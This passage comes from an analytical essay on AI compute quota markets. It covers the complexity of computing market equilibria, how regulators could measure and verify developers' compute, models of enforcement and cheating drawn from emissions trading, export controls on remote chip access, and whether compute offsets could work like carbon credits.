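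Lock, Qiu and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market*, found that how buyers value money also affects how hard an equilibrium is to compute when goods are indivisible. Economists have had a fast method for decades for the case where each buyer wants one house and values an extra dollar the same however rich they are. In a more general model, where willingness to pay can depend on wealth, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only three traders, even if all three have the same preferences.

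### Indivisible runs and games over time

With indivisible training runs, a clearing price may not exist, so NP is the right complexity class for the problem after all. Suppose five developers each want one run, and the runs need 5, 7, 8, 11 and 13 units. Each run is worth 1 per unit to its developer. At any price below 1 the developers want 44 units in total, and at any price above 1 they want none. At exactly 1 they are all indifferent, so the market clears only if some of the runs add up to exactly the cap. A cap of 21 works because 8 + 13 = 21, and a cap of 23 works because 5 + 7 + 11 = 23, but a cap of 22 has no clearing price because no combination of runs adds up to it.

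Deciding whether a quota market has a clearing price is NP-hard in general, because deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total is NP-complete. Five runs give only 32 combinations, but 50 runs give about 10^15. A regulator could avoid checking most of these combinations by measuring runs in fairly large units. A computer could then take the runs one at a time and record every total it can reach, which takes at most about 50 million steps for 50 runs and a cap of a million units.

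Games over many periods can be harder still. Welsh and colleagues cite a 1964 proof that stochastic games, in which chance and the players' choices determine what happens next, have equilibria in which each player's strategy depends only on the current situation. But the number of situations can be enormous, as it was in the offset market with eight firms that Welsh and colleagues studied. Goldberg notes that when a short program describes an enormous game, the search for an equilibrium may fall outside PPAD, because a computer may not be able to check a proposed equilibrium quickly.

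No published hardness proof appears to address allowance or offset markets specifically. General hardness results don't automatically apply to them, because a special case can be much easier than the class it belongs to. For example, finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is PPAD-complete in general, but there is a fast method for zero-sum games.

### Approximation and the results of 2026

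A regulator doesn't need an exact equilibrium, but the known fast methods guarantee only a rough approximation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that when payoffs are between 0 and 1, the best fast method for two players guarantees only that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy. For three players the limit is 0.5, and the standard way of adding players to such a method raises it to 0.75 for five. With five developers whose payoffs could each vary by $10 billion, one might still be able to gain $7.5 billion by changing its strategy. That guarantee is close to useless, although a method can do much better on a particular game than in the worst case.

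Deng and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a fixed guarantee below 1 for every number of players. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that solving End of the Line takes roughly 2^n steps when the two programs have a combined length of n.

PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a similar assumption about logical formulas. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a refutation of ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, discovered by an internal Claude model, for deciding whether a formula of a standard type can be true. The method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. Deng and colleagues explain that these results don't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original version already allows for speedups as small as those in the new algorithms.

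The savings also appear only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two versions just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. A theorem about how running time grows can therefore be correct and still make no difference to any problem anyone will ever solve. The same caution applies to proofs that a problem is hard.

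Other work from 2026 strengthens the hardness results. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that PPAD's problems stay hard even when a solution has to satisfy only most of their conditions. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) show that, if the conjecture is true, finding an equilibrium in some markets with many goods is PPAD-hard, even if all buyers have equal budgets and will accept a bundle slightly worse than the best they can afford. A regulator that gave every developer the same amount of artificial money to spend on many kinds of allowance could in theory face this problem.

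Cryptography provides separate evidence that PPAD-complete problems are hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) concerns finding Tarski fixed points, which is no harder than PPAD, so if this problem has no fast solution, neither do the PPAD-complete problems. Tarski fixed points arise in games where each player wants to do more when the others do more, as in some races. With a few developers, these fixed points are easy to find. Every developer starts at the lowest level of compute and repeatedly moves up to its best response. If five developers each have 1,000 levels to choose from, this stops within 5,000 rounds, because at least one developer moves up in every round before the last.

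None of this work gives a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, so the standing of PPAD has hardly changed.

### Five developers with four options each

The hardness results are about large games, but a market of frontier developers would be small. If five developers each choose between four levels of compute, there are 4^5 = 1,024 outcomes. To test whether an outcome is a pure equilibrium, a computer compares each developer's payoff with the three that developer could get by switching to another level. That is 15 comparisons per outcome and 15,360 for the whole game, which a computer can do in well under a millisecond.

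Mixed equilibria take more computation to find, but the amount is still manageable. A computer can go through the sets of options that each developer might use with positive probability. A developer with four options has 15 such sets, so five developers have 15^5 = 759,375 combinations. For each combination, the computer solves equations for the probabilities that make every option in a developer's set equally good for that developer. These equations are linear for two developers, but for five they contain products of up to four probabilities, so the computer may find only a close approximation.

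The number of possible outcomes grows quickly in a more realistic model. Twenty developers with four options each have about a trillion outcomes. If five developers choose among the same four options every month for a year and fix their plans in advance, there are 4^60 outcomes, or about 10^36. Working backwards from the last month avoids most of this growth, as long as a few numbers, such as each developer's allowances, summarize everything that affects later months.

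### Is a hard equilibrium still a prediction?

The computer scientist Kamal Jain has argued that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't find it either. Traders and exchanges make their decisions with brains and computers, so a large enough computer could simulate the whole market. If every market reached equilibrium quickly, simulating it would be a fast way to find the equilibrium. So if no fast way exists, some markets must fail to reach equilibrium in a reasonable time.

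One reply is that real markets aren't worst cases. The games in hardness proofs encode long, winding lines, and no regulator would design a market that way. Earlier researchers also showed that a computer can quickly solve two-player games with random payoffs.

But real payoffs aren't random either, and the hard cases aren't just rare accidents. Chen and colleagues consider what happens to the hardest two-player games when every payoff changes by a small random amount. In linear programming, such changes make the hardest cases easy for a standard method. For Nash equilibria, a method that was fast on average after such changes would give a fast randomised method for every problem in PPAD.

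How much the objection matters for compute quotas depends on the market's design. It doesn't apply to a market where price-takers trade one divisible allowance, because an exchange could find the price by bisection. It matters little for a single round of trading among five developers, and more for a market like the one with eight firms and offset credits, where Nash-DQN seems not to have found an equilibrium after 20,000 rounds of training. It would be optimistic to assume that the firms themselves would find one. Anyone who cites an existence theorem in favour of such a market should also take the hardness theorems seriously.

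Even if an equilibrium is easy to compute, the market may not reach it. Economists could estimate the cheapest way to meet the American cap on sulphur dioxide emissions, but many utilities passed up profitable trades in the market's first two years.

### Payoffs that only the developers know

All these calculations assume that the payoffs are known. The game with five developers and four options each has 5,120 payoffs, one for each developer in each outcome. A regulator would have to get them from the developers, which may gain by misreporting.

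Errors in the estimated payoffs can easily matter more than errors in the calculation. In the example with three price-taking developers and 15 allowances, the first unit of compute is worth 10 to developer 1. If the regulator overestimates the value of that unit and each later one by 1, it will predict a price of 3.33 instead of 3, which is 11% too high. By comparison, ten steps of bisection leave an error of at most 0.01 in the price.

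An exchange doesn't need to know the payoffs if it can ask traders what they want at various prices. Lock and colleagues studied how many such questions it takes to find an approximate equilibrium in their housing market. With two traders, each additional digit of accuracy requires at most a fixed number of extra questions, but with four or more, it multiplies the number of questions. A market in one divisible allowance avoids this growth however many developers take part, because the exchange has only one price to find.

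The answers may not be honest, however, since a large buyer can gain by understating what it wants. A regulator could try to infer the true values from developers' past behavior, but it would need accurate figures on how much compute they used.

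## Can a regulator verify how much compute a developer used?

With access to a developer's data centres, a regulator could already estimate the developer's total compute fairly well from its chips, its electricity use and cloud companies' billing records. The regulator would struggle to prove how much of that compute went into training and how much into inference. Governments now mostly rely on what developers report. A developer that can hide some of its use needs fewer allowances, which lowers the price for everyone and so affects the equilibrium as well as the cap.

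### How regulators measure carbon

A power station can work out its carbon dioxide emissions in two ways. Monitors in the smokestack can record the concentration of the gas and how fast the smoke flows, which together give the tonnes emitted each hour. The operator can also calculate emissions from its fuel records. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and a carbon dioxide molecule has a mass of 44. A plant that burns 1,000 tonnes of coal containing 70% carbon therefore emits about 2,570 tonnes. An inspector can check that figure against the supplier's invoices and the electricity the plant sold.

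Chemistry fixes the relation between fuel and emissions, but the relation between electricity and FLOP changes with every generation of chips. An inspector checking a power plant's emissions also doesn't need to know what anyone did with the electricity. Two of the three proposals for compute quotas would require the regulator to know what the compute was used for, because Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference and Christoph only high-stakes training runs.

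### What a regulator can observe of compute

The number of chips a developer has limits how much compute it can use. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so 10,000 of them could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If large training runs achieve 30–50% of the maximum, the developer would have used between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is about two thirds higher than the bottom, so a regulator would need better data to decide how many allowances the developer owed.

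Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor compute, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it. These are the ones most useful for measurement:

| What the regulator observes | Quantity | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | An upper limit | Nothing | Near-term |
| Location of chips | Where the capacity is | Nothing | Near-term, using software |
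| Power use | A rough estimate | Very little | Deployable for rough estimates |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | Who the customer is | Deployable |
| Patterns in the workload | Which chips are busy | Probably training or probably not | Deployable if companies cooperate |
| Counters on the chip | The number of operations | Little on their own | Needs research |
| Logs of a training run | Compute used in a declared run | That the run produced a given model | Needs research |
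| Physical inspection | The number of chips | Whatever staff and files reveal | Deployable |

"Deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. It doesn't mean that any regulator uses it.

A server can help locate a chip by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. That would help a regulator work out which country a chip is in, but not how much it has been used, because an idle chip can reply as well as a busy one.

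Data centres already have electricity meters, and a large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar reading, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify one as the other. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances are for power, so a meter would at least measure the right quantity. The regulator would still have to work out how much of the reading was inference.

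Cloud companies record how many chip-hours each customer uses, on which chips and with what network connections. A regulator could learn a lot from these records about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips. The records are weaker evidence about Google, because it would be reporting on its own developers. Providers also can't see how much compute a customer uses elsewhere.

Large clusters are also outgrowing single buildings. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes work by Google, Cisco and Marvell on networks that link data centres across regions. A regulator that limits a developer's total compute can add up the readings from all its sites. To enforce Christoph's threshold for individual training runs, it would also have to know which sites were working on the same run.

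A counter on each chip would be the closest equivalent to a smokestack monitor. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat. One proposed alternative would place 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, it would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

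### Telling training from inference

In tests on data from a cooperative computing centre, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms. For example, if 20 jobs out of 1,000 were training runs and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 19 of the runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Accuracy falls when developers spread a run over several providers, and Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested the software against companies trying to fool it.

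A regulator could distinguish training from inference by checking whether the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, keep changing in memory. Training changes them repeatedly, and ordinary inference doesn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as moderately feasible and expects it to take less than three years to develop. The number format is a less reliable clue. The paper points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference.

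Even if a regulator could measure compute perfectly, it might still have trouble classifying it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer then updates the weights. Producing the answers is the same computation as serving a customer, but its purpose is training. A regulator that capped only training or only inference would have to decide which category this computation belongs to, and the decision would matter a great deal to developers.

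Two other methods would let a developer prove what it did without handing over its model. The developer could save copies of the weights during training, and an inspector could rerun a few stretches of training to check that they lead from one copy to the next. Alternatively, the chip could sign a statement about the program it ran. The H100 has a protected area for this purpose, but according to Ansari such systems don't yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training runs use thousands.

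The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference as things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. The difference is partly about trust, because audits work much better when the developer gives inspectors access, as a company under domestic law would have to. For hardware that rival states could rely on, the board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

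### What governments check now

Ansari concludes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its developer. The United States had a reporting threshold until January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked the order that set it. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers.

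Checks on the chips themselves have gone further. Under a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, certain licence applicants must have an independent laboratory test every shipment of chips and must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The recipient must screen its customers. The government therefore learns something about who can use the chips, but not how much computing the chips do.

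Under a proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), auditors of the largest data centres could receive regular usage reports, with inspections to follow. In one version, auditors would send challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply would suggest that a chip was busy with undeclared work. If 1% of a company's chips were doing undeclared work and the test never failed, checking 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

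### How much would a developer hide?

A regulator doesn't have to catch every violation, because developers will be honest if the expected penalty for cheating is larger than what they save by it. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, and Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, work out how much firms cheat when the expected penalty is too small to deter them.

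Suppose developer i holds h_i allowances after trading and uses x_i units of compute. It reports only as much use as it has allowances for, and hides the rest, v_i = x_i − h_i. Let f(v) be the penalty it expects for hiding v units, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Its payoff is

B_i(x_i) − p(h_i − e_i) − f(x_i − h_i).

One more allowance costs p and lets the developer hide one unit less, which saves it f'(v_i), the marginal expected penalty. A developer that hides anything therefore keeps hiding more until

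f'(v_i) = p.

It also uses compute until another unit is worth p, exactly as an honest developer would at the same price.

Suppose the three developers who share 15 allowances each face an expected penalty of v + v²/2 for hiding v units of compute. The marginal penalty is 1 + v, so at an allowance price of p each developer hides p − 1 units. Together they want to use 24 − 3p units and hide 3(p − 1) of them, so they need 27 − 6p allowances. Demand equals the 15 available when p = 2, down from 3 without hiding. Each developer then hides 1 unit, and they use 8, 6 and 4 units, for a total of 18 under a cap of 15.

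This is a price-taking equilibrium, but the cap no longer limits compute to 15. The earlier existence proof still works if we subtract the expected penalties from the sum it maximises, because a penalty that rises at an increasing rate keeps the payoffs concave.

The regulator might not notice, because the developers end up holding 7, 5 and 3 allowances, as they would if they were all honest, so the trades look the same. Only the price differs, and the regulator doesn't know that it should be 3.

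Developer 3, which sells allowances, would prefer stricter enforcement. It cheats as much as the others but ends up with 18.5 instead of 19.5, because its two spare allowances now sell for 2 each instead of 3. Developer 1 gains 3 and developer 2 gains 1. In a real market, companies with allowances to sell might be useful allies for an inspector.

Trade also changes who cheats. If each developer had a fixed quota of 5 units and the same penalties applied, developer 1 would hide 2 units, developer 2 would hide 1 and developer 3 would comply. Total use would again be 18 units. Developer 3 cheats under trading because it can sell an allowance for more than the penalty on its first hidden unit. This matches a result in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler, 1990). When the marginal penalty rises with the size of the violation, a permit market can lead every firm to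 cheat, including firms that would have complied with a fixed limit.

### Setting the fine

Stranlund and Dhanda show that a firm complies if and only if the price is no higher than the marginal expected penalty on the very first unit it hides. In the example, that penalty has to be at least 3. If the marginal penalty starts at a chosen level and rises by 1 for each hidden unit, the results are:

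| Penalty on the first hidden unit | Price | Hidden by each developer | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 0 | 15 |

These are expected penalties, so if the regulator detects a hidden unit only 10% of the time, the fine has to be 30 to make the expected penalty 3. A tighter cap also needs stronger enforcement. With 9 allowances instead of 15, the allowance price under honest reporting would be 5, and an expected penalty of 3 would no longer be enough.

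Stranlund (2006), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, reports that the American sulphur dioxide programme set its fine at $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars, while allowances rarely cost more than $200. At those prices, cheating would have paid only if the chance of detection was below about 10%, and compliance was close to perfect. In Santiago, Chile, however, weak enforcement and widespread violations held back a market in particle emissions. Violations were also common under older American pollution rules; Keeler cites a study from the late 1970s in which 65% of the facilities sampled broke air pollution limits at some point.

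The EU's fine of €100 a tonne is smaller relative to the allowance price, which was about €73 in 2025. Since a firm that gets caught also owes the missing allowance, cheating would pay if the chance of detection was below 42%, ignoring the inflation adjustment. The chance is safely above that for a power station with good fuel records, but it might not be for a developer if the regulator can't tell training from inference.

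A regulator could instead expect some cheating and issue fewer allowances. With a marginal penalty of 1 + v, issuing 9 allowances would lead the developers to hide 2 units each and use 15 in total. But the regulator would need to know what compute is worth to the developers and pay for collecting fines. Stranlund proves that, under common assumptions, a constant penalty per unit that makes everyone comply reaches the same target at a lower expected cost. In this example the constant penalty would be 3, no higher than the marginal penalty the cheating developers would face. Stranlund also suggests tying the fine to the current allowance price, so that the regulator doesn't have to predict that price.

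A constant penalty that is too low acts as a price ceiling, as the penalty for missing allowances did in the earlier model. With an expected penalty of 2 per hidden unit, the price in the example rises no higher than 2, and the developers again use 18 units.

A flat fine, by contrast, is the same for any violation, so a developer that decides to risk it might as well hide all its compute use and sell all its allowances. Suppose the expected fine is 20. At price p, developer 1 gains 10p − p²/2, before the fine, by using its full 10 units without allowances. This gain reaches 20 when p is about 2.25. Below that price, everyone complies and total demand is more than 17.2 allowances. Above it, developer 1 wants none and the other two together want less than 9.5. Total demand never equals the 15 allowances available, so no price clears the market, as was the case with indivisible training runs.

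An expected fine above 25.5 would make developer 1 comply at a price of 3 and restore the equilibrium. Complete disregard for the rules would also be easy to detect. Keeler notes that it is rare wherever regulators make some effort, and a frontier developer with no allowances and several busy data centres would draw an inspection. Even if the fine is flat, the chance of detection probably grows with the size of the violation, which gives the developer some reason to limit it.

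### Whom to audit

All three developers in the example hide the same amount of compute, although it is worth more to developer 1 than to developer 3. Stranlund and Dhanda prove that this holds for any firms that face the same price and expected penalties. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore audit all developers equally, unless some are harder to audit or punish. If one developer cheats more than another, its data centres are probably harder to inspect.

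Malik shows that auditing the biggest users more often makes trading less efficient. If a developer's chance of an audit rises with its compute, the developer has a reason to use less than the price alone would justify. Suppose each extra unit raises that chance by one percentage point and the developer would owe a fine of 20 if caught. Each extra unit then adds 0.2 to the expected fine, so the developer stops adding compute while another unit is still worth 0.2 more than the price. Compute therefore no longer goes to whoever values it most. Trading stays efficient if the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation.

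Malik also warns that cheating makes it harder for a small market to reach equilibrium and stay there. If inspectors catch developer 1 and it becomes honest, it needs more allowances, so the price rises from 2 to 2.2. The other two respond by hiding 1.2 units each instead of 1, so total use falls only from 18 to 17.4. In a market with thousands of firms, one firm becoming honest would have no noticeable effect on the others.

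Companies that can move the price complicate this further. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) describe earlier work showing that market power, and the initial permit allocation that creates it, affects every firm's compliance. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, finds that a powerful firm may hold more permits than it needs, and that some cheating can be socially desirable because it offsets part of the harm from market power. That offset would do little to reassure a regulator whose cap exists for safety reasons.

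One advantage of a small market is that a regulator could afford to audit all five developers every year. The uncertainty would then be about what the auditors find. The classic models assume that an audit reveals a firm's exact emissions, which is their weakest assumption when applied to compute. Requiring developers to report their own use would help. *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement* (Stranlund and Chavez, 2000) finds that self-reporting can reduce monitoring costs, but someone would still have to be able to show that a report is false.

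### A FLOP buys more every year

Even if the measurements were perfect, a FLOP would not have a fixed effect the way a tonne of carbon dioxide does, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

AI capabilities are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that this length has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. These figures overstate the progress per FLOP because developers also used more compute. Ansari reports that the compute used to train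 frontier models has doubled about every six months.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A constant cap of 15 units would then support as much capability after three years as 120 units do today. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year. Banking would make this less effective, because an allowance saved for a year would support twice as much capability when the developer used it.

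As training runs grow, more models cross the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. But as developers become more efficient, models below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Neither trend matters to a regulator that wants to limit electricity use, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of electricity whatever model it trains. But a regulator that wants to limit dangerous capabilities would have to keep testing models and adjusting the cap, and developers would have to guess those adjustments when deciding what an allowance was worth.

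Even the count of operations depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. US export rules adjust for this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format. A quota in plain FLOP would need a similar correction, or developers would owe more allowances just for using formats with fewer bits.

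### When the compute moves abroad

A cement works that moves abroad to avoid a carbon price has to ship its cement back, whereas a developer that rents chips abroad only has to send data. In the example, suppose compute abroad costs 2 more per unit than compute at home and needs no allowances. No developer would then pay more than 2 for an allowance. The developers would use 15 units at home and 3 abroad, the same result as with an expected penalty of 2 per hidden unit, except that none of them would have broken the law.

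American export controls had a gap of this kind for years. They restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely didn't count as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the controls therefore didn't stop a data centre in a third country from serving customers who would have needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. In May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS issued a reminder that companies with headquarters in China need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they are located, but this didn't close the gap for rented computing power.

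A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting too. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and data centres already providing this much compute have 90 days to get a licence.

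Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for a year, they would perform about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a single model. The limit is low for a frontier developer, since OpenAI used more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

A compute quota could copy the principle that the obligation falls on the company rather than the data centre. A developer would then owe an allowance for each unit of compute it used, at home or abroad. But the American rule limits how much capacity a data centre may offer certain customers, and it depends on what the exporter knows. A quota regulator would have to add up what each developer actually used across all providers and countries, and foreign providers may have no duty to answer its questions.

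The supply of chips could give a regulator some leverage. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Belfield proposes that governments make access to such chips conditional on following the rules. A foreign data centre that wanted new chips might then have to report its customers' compute use.

The November rule doesn't do this for American developers. It adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A quota regulator could learn from those reports how many chips an American developer had in Malaysia, but not how much it computed with them.

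## What could count as a compute offset?

A company that has emitted a tonne of carbon dioxide can pay somebody to remove a tonne from the air. Québec's environment ministry notes that this works only if the gas then stays out for a very long time, such as 100 years. A finished training run can't be undone, because even if the developer deletes the model, copies may survive, and its staff still know how they built it. A compute offset could therefore only be a cut in somebody else's compute, or a safeguard that makes compute less dangerous.

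A cut elsewhere may not make up for the extra compute either. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, give the example of Germany paying for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia and counting the avoided emissions towards its own target. That makes sense because a tonne of emissions does the same damage in either country. But suppose a thousand small companies each switch off a few chips, and a frontier developer uses the credits to train a larger model. Total compute stays the same, but the most capable model becomes more capable. Offsets therefore suit a cap on total compute better than a cap meant to limit the capability of frontier models. If the regulator only wants to limit emissions from data centres' electricity, it could accept ordinary carbon credits.

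Like carbon credits, compute credits would need a baseline and a test of additionality. Any change that earns credits would also have to last, and an inspector would have to be able to check it.

### Idle and scrapped chips

A cloud company outside the cap could switch off chips and sell credits for the compute it didn't use. The baseline is hard to estimate because companies replace chips often. A company about to retire a thousand old chips anyway could claim credits for them. Its customers could also rent chips elsewhere, a problem called leakage. For projects that pay landowners not to log, Romm and colleagues report that estimates of leakage through the timber market are typically above 70%. If 70% of the cancelled computing moved to other data centres, ten credits would represent only three units of real reduction.

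An inspector would also have to verify that the chips were idle. The AI Futures Project mentions proof-of-work as an alternative to leaving chips idle. The chip does a useless calculation whose answer is easy to check, which shows that it isn't busy with anything else. But this uses a lot of electricity, and the chip can go back to training models as soon as the payments stop.

Destroying chips is permanent and easy to witness. If the chips are new, additionality is hardly in doubt, since nobody would scrap a working H100 without the credit. But the chipmaker could sell a replacement, unless its factories are already at full capacity or a government limits production. And if the credits were worth more than the chip, companies would order chips just to destroy them.

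### Compute moved to serving customers

The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum of 70% for outside customers could become a credit. A developer outside the cap would earn credits when it moved compute from training to inference. This would make sense only under a cap on training. Under Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, it would reward the activity that the cap limits.

As under the minimum itself, a growing company could train more than before and still earn these credits. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, using 40 for customers and 60 for training. A year later it has 200 units, using 110 for customers and 90 for training. The share used for customers has risen from 40% to 55%, so a baseline of 40% would earn the developer 30 credits even though its training compute has grown by half.

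Serving customers can also help with training. A developer could have an outside company generate training data with its model and buy the data back, or train on records of customers' use. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree to do neither, so auditors would have to track the data as well as the compute.

### Published safety research

A developer could instead earn credits for compute it spends on safety research. Most research probably advances both safety and capabilities, so a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish all results and code by default, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The share of compute that companies must spend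 this way would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if they spent all of it on capabilities, and could later rise to 25%.

Publication is permanent and easy to check, but it may make the research less useful. Companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it.

The AI Futures Project proposes this as a minimum, which needs no baseline because every developer has to reach the same share. A credit would need a baseline, since developers already do some safety research and could publish it for credit without doing any more. The credit would also allow extra capabilities work. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that a 25% share for safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. At that rate, moving one unit from capabilities to safety reduces capabilities work by 0.8 units. If the developer earned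 a full unit of credit and spent it on capabilities, its capabilities work would end up 0.2 units higher than before the move. A credit of 0.8 units would leave capabilities work unchanged and add a unit of safety research, which might be worthwhile.

### Evaluated safeguards

Christoph's risk multiplier already rewards safeguards, because safer developers need fewer permits. The multiplier depends only on how safe a developer is now. An offset would reward improvement, so a careless developer that improved could earn more than one that had always been careful. Developers would also have a reason to put off new safeguards until the regulator had set their baselines.

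Safeguards can also lapse, for example if a developer weakens a filter after the evaluation or somebody steals the model. The AI Futures Project suggests that several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, could estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and that the government could average their estimates. It expects companies to pressure the assessors. A regulator can raise a multiplier when a safeguard fails, but by then another developer may have bought and used a credit. Safeguards therefore work better as a risk weight than as an offset.

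### How many carbon credits were real

Regulators have tried to estimate baselines for carbon for more than twenty years, mostly with poor results. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land without a project or the same factory before it could earn credits. About five in six of the credits covered (812 million of 972 million) probably represented no real reduction.

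| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

Probst and colleagues count the last two rows as zero, which may be too harsh, because a study can miss a small effect. But they also leave out forests that later burn and reductions that two parties claim, and counting these would lower the share. Researchers disagree about individual projects even in hindsight. Two teams examined the same 26 deforestation projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5%.

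The gas projects probably wouldn't have happened without credits, since destroying waste gas earns nothing else. They fell short because the credits gave factories a reason to produce more of the gas. Plants in Russia abruptly did so once they could earn credits for destroying it. A company that ordered chips just to scrap them for credits would be doing the same.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested additionality for wind farms in India. They looked for farms with credits that were clearly more profitable than a farm built without them in the same state and year, because they were larger, windier and closer to the grid. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi received credits, although a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away had been built without any, in a less windy place farther from a substation. Of 476 farms with credits, 257 met this test,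 and those farms received 52% of the credits. If polluters used those credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. Allocating credits by lottery would have given fewer to such farms.

Offsets can go to companies whose emissions are rising. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that Chinese manufacturers' emissions rose by 49% after they started offset projects. They attribute 35 percentage points to the selection of fast-growing firms and 14 to growth that the projects caused. The firms had predicted a 20% fall, according to the economists' VoxDev summary, *Paying to pollute* (2025). Their emissions per unit of output stayed flat, so they polluted more because they produced more, much like the developer that doubled its compute.

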